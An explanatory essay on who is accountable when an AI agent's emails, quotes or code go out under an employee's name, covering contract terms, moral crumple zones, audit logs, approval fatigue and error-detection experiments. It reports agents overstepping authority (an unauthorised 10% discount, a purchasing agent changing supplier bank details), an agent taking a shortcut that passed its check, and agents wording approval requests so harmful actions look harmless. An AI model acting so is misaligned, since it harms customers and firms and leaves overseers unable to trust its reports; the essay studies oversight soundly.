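# Responsibility for AI agent output sent under an employee's name

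## What does it mean to send an AI agent's work under your own name?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal in several steps and can act along the way, for example by sending messages or changing files. Companies now use agents to write emails, reports, code and official filings, and much of that work goes out under an employee's name. When some of it is wrong, the recipient writes back to that employee, who did not build the agent, may not have chosen it, and may never have read the work. Who should answer for the error and who should pay for it depend on employment law, contract law, professional rules and how people assign blame.

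### The agent and the people around it

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, similarly describes an agent in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when a goal requires them. Users hand over more to an agent than to older office software. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that users of agents delegate discretion as well as action. A mail-merge program sends the letter somebody wrote to the list somebody chose. An agent gets a goal, such as winning back customers who have stopped ordering, and the model inside it works out whom to write to and what to offer. A second layer of software then carries out the plan through mailboxes, files and other connected systems. Either step can go wrong,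 and an email sent successfully is no evidence that the plan behind it was sound.

Two organisations are normally involved. The *builder* makes the AI model or the agent product, and the *deployer*, usually the employer in an office, puts the agent to use. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. Taken alone, that definition could include the employee who uses the agent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, and do not count employees who act under a company's instructions and control as separate deployers. The guidelines are not binding and cover only the Act's transparency rules. They also seem to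 leave a gap, since an employee who quietly connects a private agent to a work mailbox is hardly acting on instructions.

The *named person* is the employee under whose name, account or signature an agent's output goes out. The customer sees only that name and doesn't know about the deployer. Managers and colleagues often also expect the named person to check the agent's work, although nobody has formally assigned the task or provided the time and authority for it. A named person in that position is an *implicit overseer*. Agent products encourage this arrangement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agent software makes the person who wants the work done oversee it too, by approving steps, judging whether they are safe and catching mistakes. They think developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that it now falls almost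 entirely on users. This is a judgement from a position paper, not a measurement, but examples are easy to find. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", which Passi and Singh quote as a concise example of the promise of human oversight.

*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and answer for it, whether or not the law attaches a penalty. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to bear a sanction. An employee can be accountable for an email, because the customer and the boss expect them to explain what happened, while the employer alone is liable. A company can also have to pay for a fault that nobody inside it ever has to explain.

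### What the named person has seen

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes a draft and the person sends it. The person can read the whole text first, and nothing goes out unless they send it, but they have not seen how the agent produced it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers discovered only when they checked its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. A similar shortcut can go unnoticed in a sales forecast, so even a sender who has read every word is vouching for work they did not see being done.

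Sometimes the person approves an action the agent proposes, such as sending a message, deleting a file or paying an invoice, without ever handling the draft. They see only what the approval prompt displays, which might be the full message or a one-line summary, and only for actions that trigger a prompt. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver deals with the agent only when it hits an obstacle, lacks a password or needs sign-off on something consequential. The approver can look at the agent's plan, but the agent does not ask for comments on it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will rubber-stamp requests, and that agents may not reliably tell which actions are consequential. For office work the second worry may be the bigger one, because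 an agent writing a persuasive email could easily offer a discount without flagging it for approval.

An agent may also act through an employee's account without asking each time. The employee may know the settings if they chose them, and can read the sent folder afterwards. But they haven't seen the message before the customer has, and the company's records may show it as the employee's act. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme is in roughly this position, but can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. An employee can usually at least change the agent's instructions.

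A single setting can determine whether employees approve the emails an AI agent sends under their name or only observe them. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, offers an agent that finds likely buyers and emails them. In HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, a guide updated in September 2026, the "Send on behalf of" field selects the employee whose mailbox the agent will use. A separate setting offers "Review before sending" or "Send automatically". Whoever configures the agent needs administrator rights or a special permission, but the set-up steps don't require that person to be the sender. A "fallback sender" covers customers whose usual contact has no connected mailbox, so an employee's name can appear on mail to customers they don't look after. With review switched on, the sender gets a notification when a draft is ready, but can turn those notifications off.

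All this supports Feng and colleagues' argument that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. Whether an agent works under an employee's name is also a design decision. Microsoft, for example, describes one of its sales agents as working "like a new sales rep" instead of on behalf of an existing one.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an account manager's agent sends 120 messages a day from the manager's own mailbox without asking each time. One message offers a customer a 10% discount on an $80,000 order. The firm does not allow that discount, but the customer accepts it. If the firm honours the offer, it collects $8,000 less.

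Products for this already exist. HubSpot's agent mainly writes first messages to potential buyers, but Microsoft's August notice to customers, *Autonomously generate quotes and drive sales with Sales Development agent* (2026), announced an agent that generates quotes for simple deals, shares them with customers and adjusts the details in response to feedback. Microsoft set general release for 30 September. A request for a discount is a common kind of feedback on a quote.

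Small changes to the set-up would greatly change the account manager's position. If the agent had only written drafts, the discount would have been on the screen before the account manager pressed send. If it had asked for approval, the discount would have been in one of 120 prompts that day. As the case stands, the account manager probably first learns of the offer when the customer accepts it. The customer would receive the same email in every version and could not tell which one happened.

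### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of why the account manager might be blamed anyway, drawing on accidents in nuclear power and aviation. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

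Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse. But the pipe had been causing problems for weeks, managers had chosen to keep the reactor running, and workers were testing valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page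 headline.

Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for her, because the pilots could have saved the aircraft. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The automation switched to a mode that left the pilots in control without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is basic airmanship, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew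 that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. French investigators included training and system feedback among the causes, while American news outlets led with the pilots.

Elish sees a mismatch between control and responsibility in both accidents. Designers, managers, regulators and machines all shared control, but responsibility stayed with whoever was at the controls. US aviation rules build in this mismatch. Under a decades-old federal regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. Certification has a similar effect, because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it does and the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. A notice telling office software users to check an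 agent's output arguably makes them responsible for its errors in the same way, whether or not its author intended that.

Elish herself sets out most of the concept's limits. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, though she expects perceptions to influence the law through press coverage and accident reports. She does not oppose automation, and credits it with making flying much safer. A moral crumple zone is also more than a scapegoat, because it can arise from the way a system divides control and responsibility, without anyone planning it. Some automated systems never produce one. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Those accidents became public slowly, after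 months of inquiry, and the technician had almost no way of knowing that the machine had failed.

That contrast suggests that people find it easier to fault someone who could have looked than someone who could see nothing. The account manager could have looked, since all 120 messages are in the sent folder. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so it would take experiments on blame to show how common it is.

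Since she wrote, a Paris appeals court has convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the Flight 447 crash. The ruling, on 21 May 2026, reversed a lower court's 2023 decision to clear both companies. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters report, contrasts the official crash investigation, which focused mainly on the pilots, with the wider chain of causes that the court traced. The dead pilots were blamed in the headlines of 2012, fourteen years before the court held the companies responsible. That verdict required a two-year deep-sea search for the flight recorders and a very long legal fight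 by the families, and nobody will put that much effort into an $8,000 discount.

### How an office worker differs from a pilot

A pilot is formally trained, licensed and legally in command. The responsibility is heavy, but it comes with the authority to overrule the machine, and the pilot knew about both when taking the job. The account manager may have had an hour's introduction to the agent, needs no licence to use it, and has no comparable rule granting command over it. Someone else may have chosen the product and set it to send automatically. Passi and Singh warn of people who remain formally accountable for outcomes while losing sight of how the decisions were made. In much office work, the responsibility isn't even formal, because nobody has written it down.

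An office also lacks a cockpit's alarms. The crew of Flight 447 had too many warnings at once, but an account manager may get none when an agent offers an unauthorised discount, and is probably busy with another customer at the time.

In other ways, the account manager's position is easier than that of the operators at Three Mile Island. The manager knows the firm's discount rules and would recognise this error at a glance, while the operators could not identify their problem that easily from their instruments. Nobody will die from the error, and hours or days may pass before the customer accepts, during which a quick correction might undo the damage.

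The comparison is weakest on publicity. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, but the discount will not get press coverage. The customer and the boss turn to the account manager because the email has the account manager's name on it. If Elish's concept applies to office work, that name has to focus blame on a person, as press coverage did in her cases.

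## How does an employee become an agent's overseer without being appointed?

Employees usually end up overseeing an agent because of documents and settings that other people created for other purposes. The builder tells users to check the agent's work, and the employer repeats the instruction to staff while setting targets that leave little time for checking. Somebody also connects the agent to the employee's account, and the records of its actions then carry the employee's name.

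### What the builder's terms ask of users

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what an agent does and shares on their behalf. Users decide what access and instructions to give the agent, and they must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes "reviewing actions and communications". OpenAI doesn't specify how much review is appropriate, so users will mostly find out whether they did enough after something has gone wrong.

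Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* is a help page for Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, browser and apps. Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude", its AI model, including messages it sends and scheduled tasks it runs while they are away. It also tells them they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for odd patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned. These statements are compatible if being responsible means setting the agent up sensibly and monitoring it, but they are much harder to reconcile if it means catching every error.

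Anthropic's practical advice, which is more useful than the general statement about responsibility, is to avoid scheduling tasks that send messages on the user's behalf and to require manual approval wherever a mistake would be hard to undo. The account manager's agent sends emails without approval, which is roughly what Anthropic warns against. If the boss chose that setting, the boss ignored the advice, but the account manager is still the "you" whom the statement holds responsible.

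Clauses like these are standard, at least in consumer terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat) as they stood on 6 November 2025, with two annotators answering 59 questions about each service. All six made the user solely responsible for outputs, and liable if a third party complained. None promised accuracy or explained how a user could control what the model produces. The researchers object that an output depends partly on the company's model and on instructions the company adds to each request, while the user can only reword the request and try again.

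That objection is weaker for an error like the unauthorised discount. A builder can't know that a particular firm forbids it, and the firm could have given the agent the rule. It makes sense for someone on the customer's side to check, but that doesn't settle which employee it should be.

Pandit and colleagues left out business contracts, which are the relevant ones when an employer supplies the agent. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement makes the "Customer" responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output". The customer is the organisation that signs, so the duty to check starts with the employer. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms likewise requires the customer to evaluate outputs and decide where human review is appropriate. The same paragraph requires the customer to notify its own users about checking facts.

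An employee who signs up for an agent privately and uses it for work contracts directly with the provider. Anthropic's terms for individuals make "you", in this case the employee, responsible for all inputs and all actions.

### How the duty reaches staff

Dartmouth's guidance for users of the agent, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, closely follows Anthropic's help page and includes the reminder that "you are responsible for anything Claude does on your behalf". The university probably meant this as a helpful warning, and the advice around it is sound. But staff will reasonably read it as their employer's rule, even though it doesn't give them time to check the agent's work or a say in how colleagues configure it.

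In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, treats AI as an ordinary work tool and recommends such a rule, requiring human review before anyone acts on AI-generated content. Her example is an employee who pastes an invented fact into a message to a client without checking it. The rule suits that case well because the employee handled the text and chose to send it. The account manager's customer, however, had the discount offer before a human could review it, so the rule fits poorly there: the manager would have broken it without doing anything that day.

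Advice of this kind is often vague about whether it means the company or the person. *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, an article by the US law firm Shumaker for business clients, concludes: "The agent acts. The business is accountable." Earlier, it says that "you and your business" are responsible for the tasks you delegate, without dividing the responsibility between the two. An employee who receives the same sentence in a staff policy has more reason to worry about that ambiguity than a business owner does.

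The principle that staff are responsible for what they send is much older than AI. Without it, anyone could blame a template or a spelling checker for a careless letter. It worked because people had normally written, or at least looked at, what they sent.

### Targets and time

An employee who checks every message falls behind a target set at the agent's speed. If the account manager spent one minute on each of the 120 messages, checking would take two hours a day. At two minutes each, which is not long for comparing an offer with a customer's history and the firm's price rules, it would take half of an eight-hour day. An employer who expects all 120 messages and a full day of other work has in effect decided that nobody will check most of the messages.

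Mitchell and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the phrase "human in the loop", which combines expectations from several fields. The human is expected to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and to give feedback that developers can use for training in machine learning. An office worker with an agent may now be doing all three at once.

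Being both user and overseer also creates a conflict of interest. If the account manager has a sales target, stopping to check the agent's emails delays messages that might bring in orders. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. They also want employers to remove targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those that reward volume, and to reward good oversight instead.

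The drawback of splitting the roles is that a separate reviewer would have to learn the customers and the discount rules, which the account manager already knows, at extra cost to the firm. I expect few employers would pay for that for routine sales emails, so changing the targets and the hours is more realistic.

Companies seem slower to reward checking AI than using it. *Where AI breaks—or breaks through*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, draws on a survey of 1,000 senior executives and reports that 81% of organisations reward skill with AI, while 64% reward judgement about it. Among the executives, 35% said it was still unclear who had the authority to challenge or override an AI recommendation. The executives' two lowest-ranked investments were preparing front-line managers to coach people who work with AI and redesigning workflows to clarify what good work looks like. In the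 institute's separate survey of 8,400 people, 65% of employees said their AI guidelines already lagged behind how they work.

### Do employees think they take the blame?

In a survey of 8,800 full-time employees, 43% said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI (IBM, 2026). In a parallel survey of 1,500 chief human resources officers, 41% believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs. IBM conducted both surveys with Oxford Economics between April and June and published the results on 21 September.

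Both figures measure perceptions. The first covers AI in general, including chatbots, and doesn't show how often the employees were at fault. The second measures what HR chiefs think about their staff, so it doesn't mean that 41% of employees feel unsafe. In Canadian HR Reporter, Lapointe warns against treating "being blamed" as the same as being unfairly disciplined. An employee whose boss criticized them for pasting in a made-up figure could truthfully have answered that they were blamed.

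IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding that companies have gaps in accountability. It sells AI services, and its marketing page *Agentic AI identity management* offers software to make agents' actions traceable. This is no reason to dismiss the survey, which is large and covers employees in 28 countries, but ideally independent researchers would repeat it with questions about specific incidents.

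In the release, 80% of HR chiefs said AI creates "invisible" work for employees, such as validating recommendations and fixing mistakes, and 42% of employees said that AI increases their work or that their work goes unrecognised. These results are consistent with employers not scheduling time for checking, though neither question measured hours.

Employees also seem to feel freer to object in companies where HR has more say. Where the HR chief at least shares responsibility for which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees feel safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where HR only advises. HR's involvement may not be the cause, since companies that give HR a say may be better run in other ways.

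Executives make the same complaint. IBM (2026) reported in June that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers it surveyed were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. These executives at least have a budget and take part in choosing the systems.

### How an agent gets into an employee's account

*Delegated access* is permission for software to act inside a system with a particular user's rights. It usually works through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. The employee signs in and accepts a list of permissions, and the mail or file system then issues the app an *access token*, a piece of data that the app sends with each request. Apps can often renew their tokens in the background, so the employee may not see the permission screen again for months. In many companies an administrator can accept the permissions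 for everyone, so the employee may never see the screen.

A token of this kind gives the agent technical rights that are broader than the employee's authority at work. Permission to send email typically covers any email. The mail system doesn't check which discounts the firm allows, so the agent can send an unauthorised offer as easily as a meeting invitation. Shumaker warns that a single agent "may inherit much of a user's digital authority". The agent doesn't receive the instructions the employee got from the boss unless somebody writes them down for it.

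Mail systems can identify both the author and the sender of a message, because assistants have long sent letters for other people. The internet's mail format has a "From" field for the author and a separate "Sender" field for whoever transmits the message. Microsoft's Exchange builds on this distinction with two permissions. "Send as" makes an assistant's message appear to come directly from the manager, while "send on behalf of" shows the recipient both names. An agent could use either permission if the company gave it its own account. HubSpot's "Send on behalf of" setting, despite its label, would normally show the customer only the employee's name.

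Programmers can usually choose whether to name an agent that worked on their code. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, stores an author and a committer with every change and takes both names from the machine's settings, so an agent running on a programmer's laptop will usually commit work under the programmer's name. A "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the change's description can name the agent as well. Some coding agents add this line by default, but users can generally turn it off. Git's *blame* command, which shows who last changed a line of code, lists the author but not co-authors.

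Some agents don't need a token. Anthropic's computer use feature lets Claude click and type on the user's screen, in programs the user has approved. Those programs receive its input as ordinary clicks and typing from a user who has already logged in.

### What a log records

The table compares what these arrangements typically leave behind. Details vary between products and with what the company has chosen to log.

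| How the agent acts | Whose name others see | What the system's log typically records |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and types in the employee's open session | The employee's | The employee's login, with nothing to mark the agent |
| Uses a token for the employee's mailbox | The employee's | The employee's account, sometimes with the ID of the app |
| Has its own account and uses "send as" | The employee's | The agent's account, sending as the employee |
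| Has its own account and uses "send on behalf of" | Both | The agent's account, sending on behalf of the employee |
| Commits code from the employee's machine | The employee's, plus the agent's if there is a co-author line | The author and committer in the machine's settings, plus any co-author line |
| Has its own account and uses its own name | The agent's | The agent's account |

IBM's marketing claim that agents' actions are "indistinguishable from a human's in the audit record" is about right for the first row and often right for the second, but it isn't true of agents in general. With "send as", the company's own administrators can tell who wrote the message, but the customer can't.

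Even an app's ID may not show whether the employee or the agent wrote an email. Suppose the account manager writes some emails by hand in the same sales software that runs the agent. The mail system could then record the same account and app for both, and its log wouldn't show which of them offered the discount. An account manager who never saw the offer can't prove it, and one who made the offer personally could blame the agent.

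The agent's own records can fill the gap if somebody keeps them and knows to look. Cowork users can review past runs of their scheduled tasks, and Anthropic lets the owners of business accounts stream Cowork events to their monitoring tools. But the records are scattered, and an investigator who checked only the audit log could miss the agent entirely. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide last updated in September, notes that the audit log still does not cover Cowork, although Anthropic's Compliance API, which companies can use to retrieve records, now does. Normally only administrators can see company-wide records of this kind, so an employee whose name is on the agent's output may depend on the employer for the evidence that would clear them.

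Approval records have a different weakness. Shumaker points out that an agent often writes its own approval request and may describe a harmful action in harmless terms. If the company later wants to show that a human was in charge, it might have only "a vague approval box and a routine click" as evidence. For the employee, that click could be worse than no record, because it shows that they approved the action but not what information they were given.

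### Giving the agent its own identity

Standards bodies are working on ways to tell agents and people apart. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible project at NIST, the US standards agency. They want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the user who delegated work to it, and log the agent's actions under its own identity. The paper is a draft made up mostly of questions, and public comment on it closed on 2 April. Since then, Fisher (2026) has argued in *Back to the Future* that AI agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers, who can use a stolen token to send mail as the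 employee.

An OAuth extension from 2020 already distinguishes impersonation, where software appears as the user, from delegation, where the token lists both the user and whoever is acting for them. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, considers delegation workable today when one agent acts for one person, such as a customer service agent that processes a refund. Problems start when that agent calls a second one, which calls a third. If the account manager's sales agent had asked a separate pricing agent for an offer, a log might list the manager and the sales agent but omit the pricing agent that came up with the 10% offer.

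A separate account for an agent isn't enough by itself. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that a hurried team connects to an existing *service account*, which belongs to software rather than a person. Within two weeks it has placed orders outside company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. No employee's name is on any of it, and investigators have only fragments of chats and tool logs to work from. Bradshaw's remedy includes a "named sponsor" for each agent and firm limits on what it may do. Naming a sponsor at least requires the company to choose someone and tell them. No technical standard can guarantee that the employer will also give that person the time and authority to do the job.

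Better identification could also leave named persons more exposed. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes leaving a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, wondering why we want to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. One aim that Booth and colleagues raise is *non-repudiation*, proof of who did something that the person can't later deny. They want to extend it from an agent's actions back to the human who authorised them. If the account manager's agent had asked for approval, a log kept for this purpose could prove that the manager approved the discount at 11:40. A reader would learn that it was the manager's sixtieth approval that morning only by checking the rest of the log.

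## Can the named person catch the agent's errors?

An account manager who reads the email offering a 10% discount will recognise the mistake, but finding it among 120 messages a day is much harder. In two experiments published in 2026, people missed more than half of the planted errors, though neither experiment involved sales emails.

### What oversight requires

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for overseeing an agent effectively. *Knowledge* means having a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its final output. *Control* means being able to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or making it ask before certain actions. *Intervention* means pausing, correcting or undoing its work before the damage spreads. Nobody can intervene well without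 the other three, since a person who can't tell that the agent is going wrong won't know when to pause it.

Passi and Singh say that builders mostly offer ways to intervene, plus some control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did, and raw records aren't a good substitute for that account. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

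A case from their laboratory fieldwork shows how much knowledge observation can require. In one task, agents had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The project's lead researcher had a quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a plot should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has gone badly wrong. But the researcher also described an error that this plot can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Only someone who knows both the flies and the software is likely to look for this error.

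The account manager meets these conditions only in part. The manager knows the discount rules but perhaps very little about how the agent fails. The sent folder holds every message but not the agent's reasons for making an offer. An administrator may control the settings, and the manager can intervene only in the hours or days before the customer accepts. A forbidden discount is visible in the text of the email, but a delivery date that the agent took from an outdated file would look normal.

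### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with anchoring, in which people who see an AI system's answer before forming their own view become more likely to agree with it. An account manager who opens a draft offering a 10% discount may ask whether 10% seems reasonable instead of whether the firm allows any discount at all. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, though agents can produce both even when the content is wrong.

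*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from repeated approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Fatigue builds up, so a break might help, but it might do little about automation bias, which can affect even the first message of the day.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to agents, and that overseeing them wears down, over time, the skills that overseers need. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise.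 The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence on lasting effects from AI consists of self-reports and early studies, so the case for permanent loss of skill is weaker than the case for approval fatigue.

Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. An employee who has read 99 good emails in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next, and may read it less carefully than if every fifth email had contained one.

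An agent whose errors are harder to catch can still do less harm overall. Suppose one agent gets 10% of its messages wrong and its user catches four-fifths of the errors, so 2% of messages go out wrong. Customers are better off with an agent that gets 1% wrong, even if its user catches none of the errors, but that user will have noticed none of the errors that customers complain about.

### How often people approve what agents ask

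The most direct figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An account manager on the sixtieth approval of the morning would already be past that 50-prompt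 mark.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic filter, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People may read an email to their own customer more carefully than a command in somebody else's project.

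The announcement also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which supports that guess. A plan is a different kind of request, and users may be changing their minds about what they want. Still, people who reject that many plans are evidently reading them. The account manager might give more attention to one question about the week's pricing than to 120 questions about individual emails.

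The filter wouldn't necessarily help with the discount. Anthropic designed it to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and it can't apply a firm's price rules unless someone supplies them.

### An experiment with planted errors

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check a document less carefully when they believe an AI "employee" wrote it. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, of whom 857 came back for the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents.

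The documents were identical within each field, but the stated author varied at random. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

The researchers measured *recall*, the share of planted errors that a manager flagged, and *precision*, the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors. They combined the two in a standard measure called the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

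F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A manager who flags every line gets perfect recall but poor precision, and so a poor F1 score. Managers in the AI-tool group caught about two errors in five, with average recall of 0.41, precision of 0.71 and F1 of 0.48. They were experienced and knew that they were reviewing documents.

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool did not significantly affect error detection, requests for further review or how managers assigned accountability. But among the 23% of surveyed managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, the AI-employee label lowered the F1 score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of about 16%, and recall from 0.37 to about 0.30.

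Managers in the same group also asked for a second reviewer more often. Almost everyone in the experiment wanted one when asking had no consequences, so the researchers attached stakes to the request. Managers who asked for review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Under this rule, the AI-employee label raised requests by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%.

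Finally, the researchers asked managers to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents. In firms with agents on the org chart, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work gave themselves 51 points and the AI system 19. Managers who were told the work came from an AI employee gave themselves about 9 points fewer and the AI about 8 more. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", because a firm can't discipline ALEX-3 and will have to hold a person accountable anyway.

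In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an interview with Dunham (2026), Wiles interprets the extra requests for review as managers "kicking it down the road". A kinder reading is that managers asked for help when they needed it. In firms with agents on the organization chart, the AI-employee label also made managers' requests match their performance better overall, which suggests that most of the extra requests came from managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors. Asking for a second reviewer after a poor review is sensible, provided that the second reviewer actually checks the output.

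### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If the 23% share held among those who finished, the subgroup had roughly 190 managers, or about 60 for each label, which is a small sample for an effect of this size. The difference between firms with and without agents on the chart is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for the F1 score, at 1% for requests for review, and only at 10% for accountability.

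Wiles and colleagues also didn't assign managers to these firms at random. Firms with agents on the org chart tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. The researchers checked whether firm size, being in the technology sector or daily use of AI explained the pattern, and none did, but something they didn't measure still could. For example, managers in these firms may have seen their own agents do good work, which would give them some reason to check less carefully.

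The detailed figures come from a draft dated 13 March 2026 and marked preliminary. A version dated 1 July has a new subtitle, and Dunham reports the same 16% fall and 23% share from it. According to the March draft, both sessions took place in January 2025. If the year is right, the managers took part before most of today's office agents went on sale.

In the full sample, the scores for the human and AI-tool labels were practically the same. Some summaries overstate the difference. For example, Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work.

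Managers' own accounts of how carefully they review are also unreliable. In firms that list agents on the org chart, 66% of managers said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere, but they scored slightly lower when reviewing work they thought came from an AI tool.

The subgroup result is a plausible warning against giving software a job title, but it needs repeating with more managers. The low catch rate across the whole sample is better supported and matters more to a named person. Wiles told Dunham that people probably do read an AI draft before sending it, "because it has my name at the bottom". The experiment didn't test that idea, and having a name on the message can't protect the account manager, because no one reads those messages before they are sent.

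### What checking everything would take

If the account manager reads all 120 messages at three minutes each, that takes six hours a day. Three minutes is an assumption, but not a high one, since the managers in Wiles's experiment had four minutes per document if they attempted all five.

The agent sends 26,400 messages over 220 working days. If we also assume that 1% of them contain an error, that makes 264 errors a year. The table applies the catch rates from the two experiments to that number.

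| Share of errors caught | Source of the rate | Errors missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Managers reviewing an AI tool's documents, Wiles and colleagues | 156 |
| 30% | Managers reviewing an AI employee's documents in firms with agents on the chart, Wiles and colleagues | 185 |
| 13.6% | Testers approving commands, Anthropic | 228 |
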